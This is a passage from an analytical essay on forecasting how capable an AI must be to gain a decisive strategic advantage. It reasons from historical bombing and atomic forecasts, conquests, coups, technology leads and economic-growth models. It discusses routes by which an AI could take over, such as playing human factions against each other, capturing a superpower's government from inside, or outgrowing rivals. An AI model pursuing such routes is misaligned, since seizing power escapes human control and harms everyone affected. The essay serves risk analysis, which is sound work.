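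Nobody ever tried the sudden mass attack the forecasters had in mind. Germany lacked the forces for it in 1939 and was busy in Poland. When the bombing started, it built up gradually, killing about 100 people in June 1940 and 1,150 in August. Holman noted that raids did most damage in cities that had not been bombed before, and that local services learned to cope. He thought a sudden mass attack in September 1939 could have been much worse than the Blitz, though he doubted it would have forced Britain out of the war.

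Planners also had a duty to prepare for the worst, which for someone ordering hospital beds means leaning towards pessimism. The mistake was to let a planning figure circulate until people treated it as a prediction. The same could easily happen to a cautious estimate of the AI capability needed for a DSA. A company might choose a low figure so that its safeguards start early, and a government might later take that figure as the level at which it could gain a DSA.

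### How many atomic bombs would defeat the Soviet Union

The question closest to a DSA arose in September 1945, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Air force planners working for Major General Lauris Norstad calculated how many bombs the country would need to stockpile. Their calculation, in the War Department's *Atomic Bomb Production* (1945), starts from a list of 66 Soviet cities of strategic importance. The first fifteen contained most of the major industry for which the planners had statistics.

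They estimated that three well-placed bombs would throw a modern city of any size into chaos, and that a few of the fifteen cities would need only one or two, for a total of 39 bombs. They added ten to disable enemy bases within range of America and ten to cut off battlefields, for instance by closing the Suez Canal. They estimated that destroying all 66 cities would take 204 bombs instead of 39.

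Many bombs would never reach their targets. The worst loss the American Eighth Air Force had suffered on one mission over Europe in its early days was 28%, so the planners assumed 35% for the first attacks. They expected about three-quarters of the remaining bombs to fall close enough. Multiplying 0.65 by 0.75 gives roughly the 48% they used:

| | Fifteen cities | All 66 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs for cities | 39 | 204 |
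| Bombs for enemy bases | 10 | 10 |
| Bombs for battlefields | 10 | 10 |
| Total that must arrive | 59 | 224 |
| Stockpile at 48% delivered | 123 | 466 |

General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, called the number excessive. He pointed out that Hiroshima no longer existed as a city, even though the area of total destruction was much smaller than the city. On his blog Nuclear Secrecy, the nuclear weapons historian Alex Wellerstein redid the calculation assuming one successful bomb per city, as Groves seems to have intended. This lowered the requirements to about 73 and 179.

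The planners had only two explosions to learn from, and they acknowledged that reliable information on Soviet industry was extremely scarce. They calculated how many bombs it would take to destroy Soviet cities, but they assumed, without discussing it, that destroying them would also destroy the country's ability and will to resist.

Four years later, Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon and five other officers examined that assumption in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). They assessed an American war plan that began with about thirty days of mainly atomic attacks on 70 target areas. Even assuming that every bomb would reach its target, they expected Soviet industrial capacity to fall by only 30 to 40%, and not permanently. They estimated that the attacks could kill as many as 2.7 million people.

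The officers concluded that the attack would not by itself "bring about capitulation" or critically weaken the Soviet leadership's hold on its people. They thought it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. Soviet forces could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, at least until they ran short of fuel. But the officers considered the bomb the only way to quickly do serious damage to vital parts of the Soviet war effort, and they favoured using it early in any war.

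The Joint Chiefs of Staff broadly accepted these conclusions. They described the conclusions about psychological effects as informed opinions on an "abstruse and controversial matter", but probably the best estimate so far. They also commissioned a separate study of the chances of delivering the bombs.

Planners in 1945 could say how many atomic bombs they wanted, but by 1949 a more careful study gave reasons to doubt that even the whole planned offensive would produce a surrender. No war took place, so nobody knows who was right.

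### Why a four-year monopoly did not become domination

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, much sooner than the twenty years Groves had expected. The United States still had a four-year lead with the most powerful weapon in the world, and it was far richer than any other country. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes the Soviet Union as absorbed in reconstruction and Britain as on the verge of a financial crisis.

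For most of that period, however, the United States had very few bombs. In July 1945, Groves had forecast three bombs in August, five in November and seven in December, which would have made fifteen in those three months alone (*Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*). But *The Early War Plans*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an early postwar plan that called for 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities when the entire stockpile was nine. The planners had no reliable information about the stockpile and assumed plenty of bombs were available. Wellerstein dates the hundredth bomb to 1948 and the four-hundredth to 1951.

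Delivering the bombs was also difficult. The B-29 bomber could reach the important Soviet cities only from bases in Europe and Asia, and the longer-range B-36 was not yet in service in 1945. In 1946 the United States had nine bombs, its bombers might have suffered heavy losses in an attack, and a large Soviet army was within reach of Western Europe. Bostrom's suggestion that the United States could have dominated the world and chose not to is therefore doubtful for the early years of its nuclear monopoly.

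American leaders were also unwilling to use the advantage they had. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that between the late 1940s and the mid-1950s several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, recoiled from the number of deaths, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

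Eisenhower's refusal came after the shortage of bombs had eased. In 1946, that shortage would have stopped even a ruthless president. By the mid-1950s the arsenal was much larger, and Eisenhower's dislike of the idea was enough to prevent a first strike. Nobody can tell whether a willing president would have succeeded by then, because the Soviet Union had its own bombs. Treating the whole period as one failed test of American power would mix these explanations together.

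The shortage of bombs may have no close counterpart in AI. Building a second atomic bomb took more uranium or plutonium, whereas a company that has trained an AI can run as many copies as its computers can handle. If the AI's plan depends on drones or missiles, though, someone still has to build them, and a lead of several years in AI might again give the leader only a handful of weapons.

### Can anyone forecast a first event?

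These episodes give sceptics a good deal of support. A forecaster with no direct precedent has to rely on a similar case, and experts may not agree on which one. The Air Staff used the bombing of London in 1917–18, and the Air Raid Precautions Department used the bombing of Barcelona. They arrived at similar multipliers, and both were much too high for the raids that followed. So agreement between forecasters who look at similar cases is weak evidence that they are right. For a DSA, the obvious cases to use are conquests and coups, which differ from one another far more than the bombings of two cities do.

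New technology can also make a forecast obsolete. The planners of 1945 sensibly looked only ten years ahead and expected better bombs. But their plan, which counted bombs per city, was out of date by 1952, when the first hydrogen bomb test released slightly more energy than 466 Nagasaki-type bombs, the total number of bombs they had wanted.

Opponents also change, unlike the physical properties that determine how much uranium a bomb needs. Physicists could rely on a cross-section once they had measured it accurately, but people in bombed cities learned to cope, and the Soviet Union, with the help of spies, built a bomb in a fifth of the time Groves had estimated.

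A forecast may change the outcome it predicts. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum led the British government to investigate the atomic bomb, and the resulting British and American reports helped launch the project that built it. The air-raid forecasts prompted civil defence and evacuation plans that probably saved lives and so made the forecasts less accurate. These precautions are unlikely to explain most of the gap between predicted and actual casualties, since the German attack was also much lighter than expected. According to Winston Churchill, whom Titmuss quoted, the forecasts also meant that ministers had to picture London in ruins whenever they considered a quarrel with Hitler.

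A conditional forecast avoids part of this problem. "If Germany drops this much on an unprepared city, this many people will die" can remain true after the city prepares. But such a forecast helps only if someone also estimates whether its conditions will hold.

Those who think forecasting is worthwhile can reply that people often know important parts of an answer long before they know the whole. Their favourite example is H. G. Wells, who described atomic weapons in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. Wells knew from the physics of his day that radium gives off an enormous amount of energy as it slowly decays. He did not know how to speed this up, but he saw that whoever did would have a terrible weapon. Pimpale takes this as a reason to expect that the first technologies to give someone a DSA will be ones people can already imagine.

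Wells deserves credit for foreseeing atomic bombs, but his success is weaker evidence than it looks. He had no way of working out how much material a bomb would take, and a forecast of the DSA threshold requires that kind of number. People also forget that he imagined weapons that never appeared, such as the Martians' heat rays.

The critical-mass estimates are better evidence for the optimists. The physicists had a formula, they could measure each input separately, and the properties of uranium didn't change while they worked. Their first answer was badly wrong, but James Chadwick could find the reason within months because Frisch and Peierls had stated their inputs. Harmon and colleagues had some of the same advantages when they estimated damage to factories and oil refineries, but they had much less evidence for judging whether the Soviet Union would give in. The British forecasts of mass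 panic had also failed at predicting how people would respond to an attack.

On balance, these cases support forecasting the parts of a DSA separately rather than making a single confident guess about the whole. Researchers can measure how often an AI breaks into a particular set of networks, for example, although the owners will patch them afterwards. Whether a government that had lost its networks would then obey the attacker is much more like the question of how bombing affects morale. A forecaster should give that step its own wide range, because precise estimates of the technical steps don't make it less uncertain.

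The cases also hint that first estimates usually set the threshold too low, but the evidence is too mixed to justify raising every early estimate for AI. Frisch and Peierls greatly underestimated how much uranium a bomb needed, the Air Staff expected far too much from each ton of explosives, and the planners of 1945 were more optimistic about destroying cities than Harmon's committee was. However, Heisenberg's estimate of two tons was far too high, and Groves thought the 1945 requirement was excessive even for destroying the cities.

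Three cases are too few to show how often such forecasts succeed, especially since these are famous ones, picked because they left good records and illustrate different kinds of error. Even if they were a random sample, counting the uranium estimate as the only success would give a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 1% to 91%. A reliable estimate would require a list of forecasts compiled without regard to how they turned out, including forecasts of weapons that nobody managed to build.

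## Arguing from past conquests and technology leads

Forecasters who ask what a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) would take often argue from smaller conquests, coups and technological leads. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, wrote that a nation with the only superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". Even if the comparison is right, it doesn't show how capable the AI would have to be.

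### How to check an analogy

A careful argument from history takes five steps:

1. Choose the cases by a rule that ignores how they turned out. "Every Spanish expedition to the American mainland before 1550" is such a rule, while "Cortés and Pizarro" is a list of winners.
2. Name the feature that made the difference, such as better weapons or a divided enemy.
3. Ask whether an AI would have that feature, and whether its opponents would resemble the losers.
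4. Look for cases that had the feature but ended without a takeover.
5. Only then estimate a number, such as how far ahead the winner was.

People tend to skip the search for failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that plotters began by seizing the telephone exchange in eight of ten successful coups and in forty of fifty failed ones. The proportion is 80% in both groups, so seizing the exchange doesn't distinguish coups that succeed from coups that fail. Someone who looked only at the successful coups could mistake it for a reason they succeeded.

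### Small forces that conquered empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used the conquistadors to argue against a view of takeover he considered simplistic, in which a new AI starts in a laboratory with little money and no army and so needs godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. His talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020) offers three counterexamples. Hernán Cortés set out against the Aztec Empire in 1519 with about 500 men. Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca Empire in the 1530s with a few hundred. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513.

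The conquistadors' equipment was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. The Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. From an inventory of their equipment, Kokotajlo would have guessed that they could beat a force ten times their size, but the empires they defeated were about 10,000 times as big.

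He explained the difference by describing conquest as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror has to look like the ruler everyone else is about to accept. He can fight his rivals one at a time and recruit the losers for the next battle. Even before the Aztecs fell, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, and the Spaniards then ruled largely through local elites and the existing system of tribute and forced labour.

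An AI might copy much of this. It could advise one human faction against another and gain power as its clients won. But critics have raised several objections to the comparison, some of them strong.

Smallpox is the most serious of these. It probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off a civil war, and within a few years it may have killed 60 to 90% of the population. It also wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command. How surprising the conquests are depends on how much strength the empires lost to the epidemics, which nobody has measured. If an empire that lost 90% of its people also lost 90% of its strength, the invaders still beat an enemy 1,000 times their size. But an empire without generals or an undisputed ruler may be much weaker than its headcount suggests. If it lost 99.9% of its strength, the ratio falls to ten, which is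 what Kokotajlo would have guessed to begin with.

Disease did not help Albuquerque, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese. But he mostly took ports, which a fleet with cannon can capture and supply by sea. His victories are good evidence that a small force can control trade routes, but much weaker evidence that it can rule a continent.

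The role of allies is harder to assess. If native troops made up 98% of the army, the conquest of Mexico was largely a war between Mexican peoples in which the Spaniards led one side. That makes the conquest less remarkable, but an AI could also exploit the many divisions in today's world. Captured rulers are a weaker parallel. Atahualpa ruled a centralised empire, so capturing him gave the Spaniards a great deal of power over it. An AI that gained complete influence over one president would still face almost two hundred other governments, several of them with nuclear weapons.

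Kokotajlo's cases are also all successes. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that a similar conqueror would turn up in the same period, and he found Albuquerque after about twenty minutes of searching. The correct prediction is some evidence for his argument, but finding another success doesn't show how many attempts failed. When a listener asked about failures, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. The same thing nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro.

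Africa and Japan are better examples of technology leads that did not quickly lead to conquest. Europeans had ships, steel and guns in Africa too, yet they conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century, when quinine gave them some protection against malaria. When Western fleets arrived in the 1850s, Japan was at least as far behind in technology as the Aztecs had been, but it modernised quickly and stayed independent. A modest advantage in technology seems to lead to conquest only when the defenders are also sick, divided or slow to learn.

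Kokotajlo gave up on the ratio of 10,000 to one after agreeing with a participant in the discussion of the talk that it was the wrong thing to estimate. The participant pointed out that a small advantage can spread through a population like an infection if every conquest supplies troops for the next. Once the advantage is large enough to start this process, the final size of the conquest depends mainly on how much there is to conquer. Similarly, the richest people in the world are not a million times cleverer than everyone else, and they would probably be about a thousand times richer in a world a thousand times bigger.

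On the infection model, a forecaster would want to know whether an AI can use each gain to make a larger one. Past conquerors could do this only up to a point. Another participant in the discussion estimated that large premodern empires generally stopped growing at about 60 million people. The Mongols reached about 110 million, and their empire split within a generation. Kokotajlo suggested that messages took too long to cross a large empire and that its people had less reason to stick together once their enemies were weak and distant. An AI that runs many copies of itself might have neither problem, so the historical limit on empires could be a poor predictor of how far the AI could expand.

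### Taking over a state from inside

A takeover may begin without an army. Adolf Hitler gained control of Germany mainly by manipulating its political system, without ever owning half of its economy. Napoleon built his Grande Armée after taking power in France. In 1757 Robert Clive, an officer of the East India Company, persuaded the commander of the Bengali army to change sides at the battle of Plassey, and within a decade the trading company was collecting Bengal's taxes. In 1917 the Bolsheviks concentrated on seizing Petrograd's bridges, railway stations and telephone exchanges.

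These men gained control of resources far greater than their own, so the cases are directly relevant to an AI or a company that starts small. Adding more successes, from Julius Caesar to modern boardroom coups, would not strengthen the argument, because people with similar skills have also failed. Hitler was already about as gifted a speaker in 1923, when he tried to seize power in Munich and went to prison. Oswald Mosley, the leader of the British fascists, was a celebrated speaker whose party never won a seat in Parliament. Hitler's later success also required mass unemployment and conservative politicians who believed they could control him.

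None of these leaders dominated the world, either. Napoleon and Hitler each took over a state and expanded until a coalition defeated them. An actor who takes over a government gains its resources but still faces its rivals.

Capturing a superpower from inside could still be the easiest way for an AI to begin. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo pictured a corporation taking over the United States government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than by war. He thought AIs would probably have taken over the corporation first. A forecast for this route needs estimates of both the capability required to capture the superpower and the further capability the superpower would need to dominate everyone else.

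The conquests and coups show that an actor can start with a tiny share of the world's strength and still win a great deal. This gives forecasters a reason to set the threshold lower than "stronger than everyone else combined". The cases don't show how much lower, because Cortés, Clive and Hitler were all about as intelligent as the people they defeated.

### A thirty-year lead over the whole world

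Technology leads look more promising because a forecaster can measure them in years. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to estimate how long a lead would need to be. He was answering people who expected AI to develop gradually, in many places at once, with no project far in front. Paul Christiano had compared such a future to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted this description for the sake of argument and claimed there was still at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to gain a DSA.

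He began with the Elo system, which chess players use to compare their strength. If one player's rating is higher than another's by d points, the expected score of the stronger player is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 400-point difference gives the stronger player about a 91% chance of winning. Kokotajlo suggested rating countries in the same way and comparing them across time. He guessed that if all of Germany in 1939, with its tanks and aircraft, had suddenly appeared in the world of 1910, it would have been about 400 points stronger than all the other countries together. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the leading country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier.

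His evidence was mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. He expected a squadron of fighter planes could keep shooting down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. Small industrial countries also conquered much larger ones throughout the colonial period.

This is suggestive, but ruling the world takes more than winning battles. The United States was decades ahead of the Taliban in almost every kind of weapon, yet the Taliban retook Afghanistan after twenty years of war. Permanent conquest was never the American aim, so this counts only partly against the claim. The imaginary Germany also has thirty years' worth of extra factories, equipment and trained soldiers. A laboratory that was thirty years ahead in ideas would have to build up all of these, and its rivals might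 notice.

If a 30-year lead was enough, faster progress should shorten the lead an actor needs. Thirty years of progress at the speed of the Industrial Revolution would take 3 years at 10 times that speed, and less than four months at 100 times.

Kokotajlo then had to explain how one project could get that far ahead. Opponents often told him that the project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He replied with a simple model in which each project either publishes its innovations or hoards them, and can use everything published plus its own hoard. Suppose that the world publishes 1,000 innovations a year, while one project hoards 60 and its closest competitor hoards 50. The leader's advantage over that competitor grows by 10 innovations a year, although the leader produces only a small part of the total.

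Competitors can learn a leader's secrets through spies and leaks, or by copying its products. Kokotajlo expected spying, leaks and copying to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would still work at about their usual pace. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. A rich parent company or a government could also fund the leader, so that it wouldn't have to sell products for competitors to copy. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but he thought secrets leak far more from an entire economy than from a single AI project.

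Other projects might also join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult, since AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself count as a project with a DSA. That is true by definition, but it weakens the conclusion, because people who worry about one project taking over the world rarely mean a coalition of nearly everyone.

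His post ends with a scenario in which the leading AI companies "go quiet" and the first is a year ahead of the second. Spying and leaks cut the lead to six months, which Kokotajlo wrote would by then be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. That arithmetic is wrong, because half a year at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution is equivalent to 5 to 50 years. A range of 15 to 150 years would require a lead of eighteen months. His own standard was thirty years, which a six-month lead would appear to meet at most speeds in the range if his figures were right, but actually meets only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

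### Why calendar leads shrink

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a worse problem. In an edit to the original post, he wrote that the argument "made a big mistake". His review explains that he had treated a lead in calendar time as if it were a lead in ideas.

The leader's lead in ideas is the number of ideas it has that its closest rival lacks. Its lead in calendar time is how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present position. If everyone starts discovering things ten times faster, the rival will get there in a tenth of the time, so the calendar lead shrinks even if none of the leader's secrets leak.

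In an example with invented numbers, a follower gains 100 ideas a year, 90 from public research and 10 from its own. The leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, so it is three years ahead. It also discovers 12 ideas of its own each year, two more than the follower. Then all research speeds up tenfold. The follower now gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the lead grows by 20 ideas a year instead of 2. After two years the leader is 340 ideas ahead, which the follower could cover in about four months.

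The result is very different if nobody publishes and each project builds only on its own earlier ideas. Kokotajlo compared this with two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. In the example, the leader stays three years ahead, which amounts to 3,000 ideas once both projects are gaining 1,000 a year.

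| | Before the speed-up | After it, if most ideas are public | After it, if every idea is private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's gain per year | 100 ideas | 1,000 ideas | 1,000 ideas |
| Leader's lead in ideas | 300 | 340 | 3,000 |
| Leader's lead in calendar time | 3 years | 4 months | 3 years |
| Lead needed, in calendar time | 30 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Lead needed, in ideas | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

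The original argument depended on the leader keeping a three-year lead while the lead it needed fell from thirty years to three. But when most ideas are public, the leader's lead in calendar years shrinks almost as fast as the lead it needs, so the speed-up only takes it from 10% of the required lead to about 11%. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

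One reader of the review suggested that the ability to gain a DSA should depend on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo thought this might well be a better approach. In the bottom row of the table, the requirement stays at 3,000 ideas whatever the pace of research, so nobody can mistake faster progress for a longer lead.

A count of ideas would give the transistor the same weight as a slightly better battery. Another reader pointed out that ideas get harder to find as a field matures, so a project might pull ahead quickly in one capability, level off, and remain behind in others. A total would hide these differences, as a composite index does.

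After the retraction, Kokotajlo still believed that faster progress shortens the lead an actor needs, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. He also thought that a DSA is probably more likely this time than during earlier accelerations, because spying and leaks won't speed up as much as AI research. But he rejected a reader's suggestion that he had only adjusted the details. He now saw a strong automatic force against any project gaining a DSA when many projects share in the progress.

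The dispute is about how much of the leader's progress comes from its own research. Kokotajlo guessed that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. The corrected model would predict roughly this difference, because a major country can keep much more of its research to itself than a company can.

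### How far ahead anyone is

Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of only months could be decisive depends on the same condition. In the passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he reasons that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. That could happen if the leader's AI did most of the research that improved it, as in the right-hand column of the table. If progress mostly came from outside, a few months' lead would be a much smaller advantage.

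Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of AI races, points out that the strong version of this scenario needs further assumptions, including that the leader can keep or extend its lead indefinitely beyond a certain point. He considers that plausible, but it doesn't follow from the speed of research alone. Anthropic made a related prediction in a pitch deck, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles.

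A forecaster needs a common measure to compare these claims with actual leads. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 7-point gap corresponds to a lead of about six months. The ECI has the faults of any composite index, but it covers all the main laboratories.

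In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI's best model had 159.4 points, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. At 14 points a year, OpenAI was between two and four months ahead of the others. Even that lead may not be real, because the error ranges overlap so much that the order of the four companies is doubtful. No company had a clear lead, although the pitch deck's prediction concerns later models and could still come true.

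Open models are ones that anybody can download and run. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January, up from three months in an October 2025 analysis. This gap matters for every possible holder of a decisive strategic advantage, because any rival with enough computers can use the best open model. A company might be far ahead of a government's own laboratories but only four months ahead of the AI that the government could download.

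The gap between countries has been larger. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months.

All these figures depend on how the analyst converts points into time. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, which is four months by Edwards and Emberson's method but would be seven months at 14 points a year. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about as many points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimates differ partly because the highest score rises in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. Yet Kimi K2.6 was almost 8 points behind the model OpenAI released three days later.

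Other measures make the countries look closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise, and a small gap near the top of a test may take a long time to close. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a much larger open model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted the results Moonshot published. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose which tests to publish, so these counts probably make its model look better than it is.

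The next table converts the ECI gaps into years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. It assumes that the leader's calendar lead stays the same length through the speed-up, which is the assumption most favourable to the leader and the one Kokotajlo withdrew.

| Lead | Calendar time | Equivalent at 10 times the speed | Equivalent at 100 times the speed | Speed-up at which it equals 30 years |
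|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over Google, May 2026 | 2.3 months | 2 years | 19 years | about 150 times |
| OpenAI over Meta, May 2026 | 3.6 months | 3 years | 30 years | about 100 times |
| Closed over open models, 2026 average | 4 months | 3 years | 33 years | 90 times |
| United States over China, average | 7 months | 6 years | 58 years | about 50 times |
| United States over China, largest | 14 months | 12 years | 117 years | about 26 times |

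At 10 times the speed, no lead on the list comes close to thirty years, but at 100 times, most of them reach it. Aschenbrenner's claim is therefore consistent with the measured leads only if progress becomes extremely fast and the leader's own AI drives most of it. If the leader's own AI doesn't drive most of the progress, the American lead over China stays at about seven months' worth of progress at today's pace, which is about a fiftieth of thirty years.

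These estimates could be too low because they cover only models that companies have released or let others test. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies stop showing what they have, so a laboratory that kept a much better model to itself would look no further ahead than before. Outsiders might learn about such a lead only from indirect signs, such as a company that keeps buying computers but releases little.

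The measured gaps also don't apply to an AI that acts for itself. Its developers have the same model and can run other copies of it, so the AI may have no technological lead over its first opponents.

### A lead is not a capability level

Thirty years was only Kokotajlo's guess, and the historical cases allow a wide range around it. Ten years of progress was enough to make a fleet obsolete, while a lead of much more than thirty didn't secure Afghanistan. If the required lead is 10 to 100 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, and AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the leader needs to be between five weeks and ten years ahead in calendar time. The historical method can't support a narrower range. Without that speedup, the required lead would be decades, and no laboratory or country is close to that far ahead.

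History also supports only a threshold relative to rivals' capabilities. The steamships of 1860 could destroy the fleets of 1850 but would have lost to the battleships of 1910, so a forecaster who wants an absolute capability level also has to predict how good rivals' AI will be.

Even then, a thirty-year lead can't be usefully converted into ECI points. At 14 points a year, it would put the holder 420 points above its nearest rival. The total gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 was 33 points. No existing test could distinguish a 420-point lead from a 200-point lead, and nobody knows what a model with either lead could do to an army or a government.

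A reader of Kokotajlo's review asked him how anyone could predict the capability needed for a DSA. Kokotajlo, too, proposed measuring each crucial capability separately. He admitted that good measures might not exist but thought people could make progress by looking for them.

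## Setting an upper and a lower limit on the capability needed

A forecaster can try to set limits on how capable an AI must be to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), even though past conquests don't show the exact level. The threshold lies between a lower limit, a capability that surely would not be enough, and an upper limit, one that surely would. Ranges proved more reliable than single guesses when physicists estimated the critical mass of uranium.

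An upper and a lower limit are easier to defend than a single number because each can rest on an extreme case. For example, a forecaster can see that a company which makes nearly everything in the world would be very hard to resist, without knowing how well an AI must hack or persuade. But both limits have to describe the same holder and the same rivals, and the method works only if a more capable AI never lowers the chance of success. That condition could fail if a government built an AI too capable for it to control, so the forecaster has to assume that the AI either obeys its holder or is the holder.

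### Producing half of the world's output

For its upper limit, the MTAIR project imagined an AI project that grows economically until it produces more than half of the world's output, without seizing anything, manipulating anyone or attacking an opponent. MTAIR assumed that such a project would by then have taken over most of the world peacefully. This is an upper limit because a project that also used manipulation or force should need less of an advantage.

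The time this takes depends on how much faster the project grows than everyone else. Let P be the project's yearly output, W the output of the rest of the world, and gP and gW their growth rates, compounded continuously. After t years,

P/W = (starting P/W) × e^((gP − gW) × t)

The project produces half of the world's output when P/W reaches 1. If it starts with 0.1%, which is about $100 billion a year, P/W starts at 1/999 and has to grow 999-fold. The natural logarithm of 999 is 6.9, so

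t = 6.9 / (gP − gW)

With a difference of 1.0, the project's output relative to everyone else's grows 2.7-fold each year, and the project needs about 7 years. With a difference of 0.1, it needs 69 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year. A project that grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3% would still need about 30 years.

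A larger starting share helps a great deal:

| Starting share of world output | Difference of 0.1 | Difference of 0.3 | Difference of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 69 years | 23 years | 7 years |
| 1% | 46 years | 15 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 22 years | 7 years | 2 years |
| 25%, roughly the United States today | 11 years | 4 years | 1 year |

MTAIR compared this time with the project's lead, because the project grows faster only until a rival has equally good AI. Epoch AI's scores imply leads of about two to fourteen months. Growing 999-fold takes ten doublings, so even with a fourteen-month lead, the project would have to double its relative output every 43 days. With the four-month lead of closed models over open ones, it would have to do so every 12 days. A project with a growth difference of 1.0 that lost its edge after fourteen months would have grown from 0.1% of world output to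 0.3%.

### Growing faster by being bigger

In MTAIR's calculation, the project pulls ahead because it has better AI. A country might also pull ahead because it is bigger, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI.

Countries today grow roughly exponentially. If two of them grow at the same rate, and one is eight times as big as the other, it stays eight times as big. But once AI and robots can do all work, an economy can spend its output on making more workers, who produce more output, and the growth rate itself may rise. Most economists don't expect so large an acceleration, as Forethought acknowledges. Its illustration uses this equation:

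Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start and k is a constant. At any moment the growth rate is k × Y, so an economy that is twice as big grows twice as fast. (The equation reaches infinity on a definite date, so it can only describe growth before physical limits stop it.)

Suppose the leader's economy is 50% bigger than the follower's. At 3% growth, the leader is about 14 years ahead. Forethought points out that if both later reach the stage where output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as big as the follower's and produces more than 99% of their joint output. This is the same idea as Kokotajlo's two identical cars on a motorway, and it has the same weakness, because the leader stays 14 years ahead only if the follower can't copy anything.

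Trade is another difficulty. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so if the United States, with a quarter of world output, cut itself off, the other three-quarters could outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can cut itself off without this risk. Forethought thinks AI could bring the United States to that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A country that already has a quarter of the total can't increase its share eightfold, so Forethought multiplied American output by eight and left everyone else's unchanged, which gives the United States a little over 70%. The same calculation gives China two-thirds. The calculation is generous because it assumes that nobody else gains anything from AI in the meantime.

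No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips require machines and materials from many countries, and if the United States lost access to the Dutch company ASML, it would have to rediscover how to make ASML's chipmaking equipment. Forethought supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output and could recover quickly if its economy was doubling every year. But a country that stopped trading with everyone would probably lose more than the others, which could still trade with one another.

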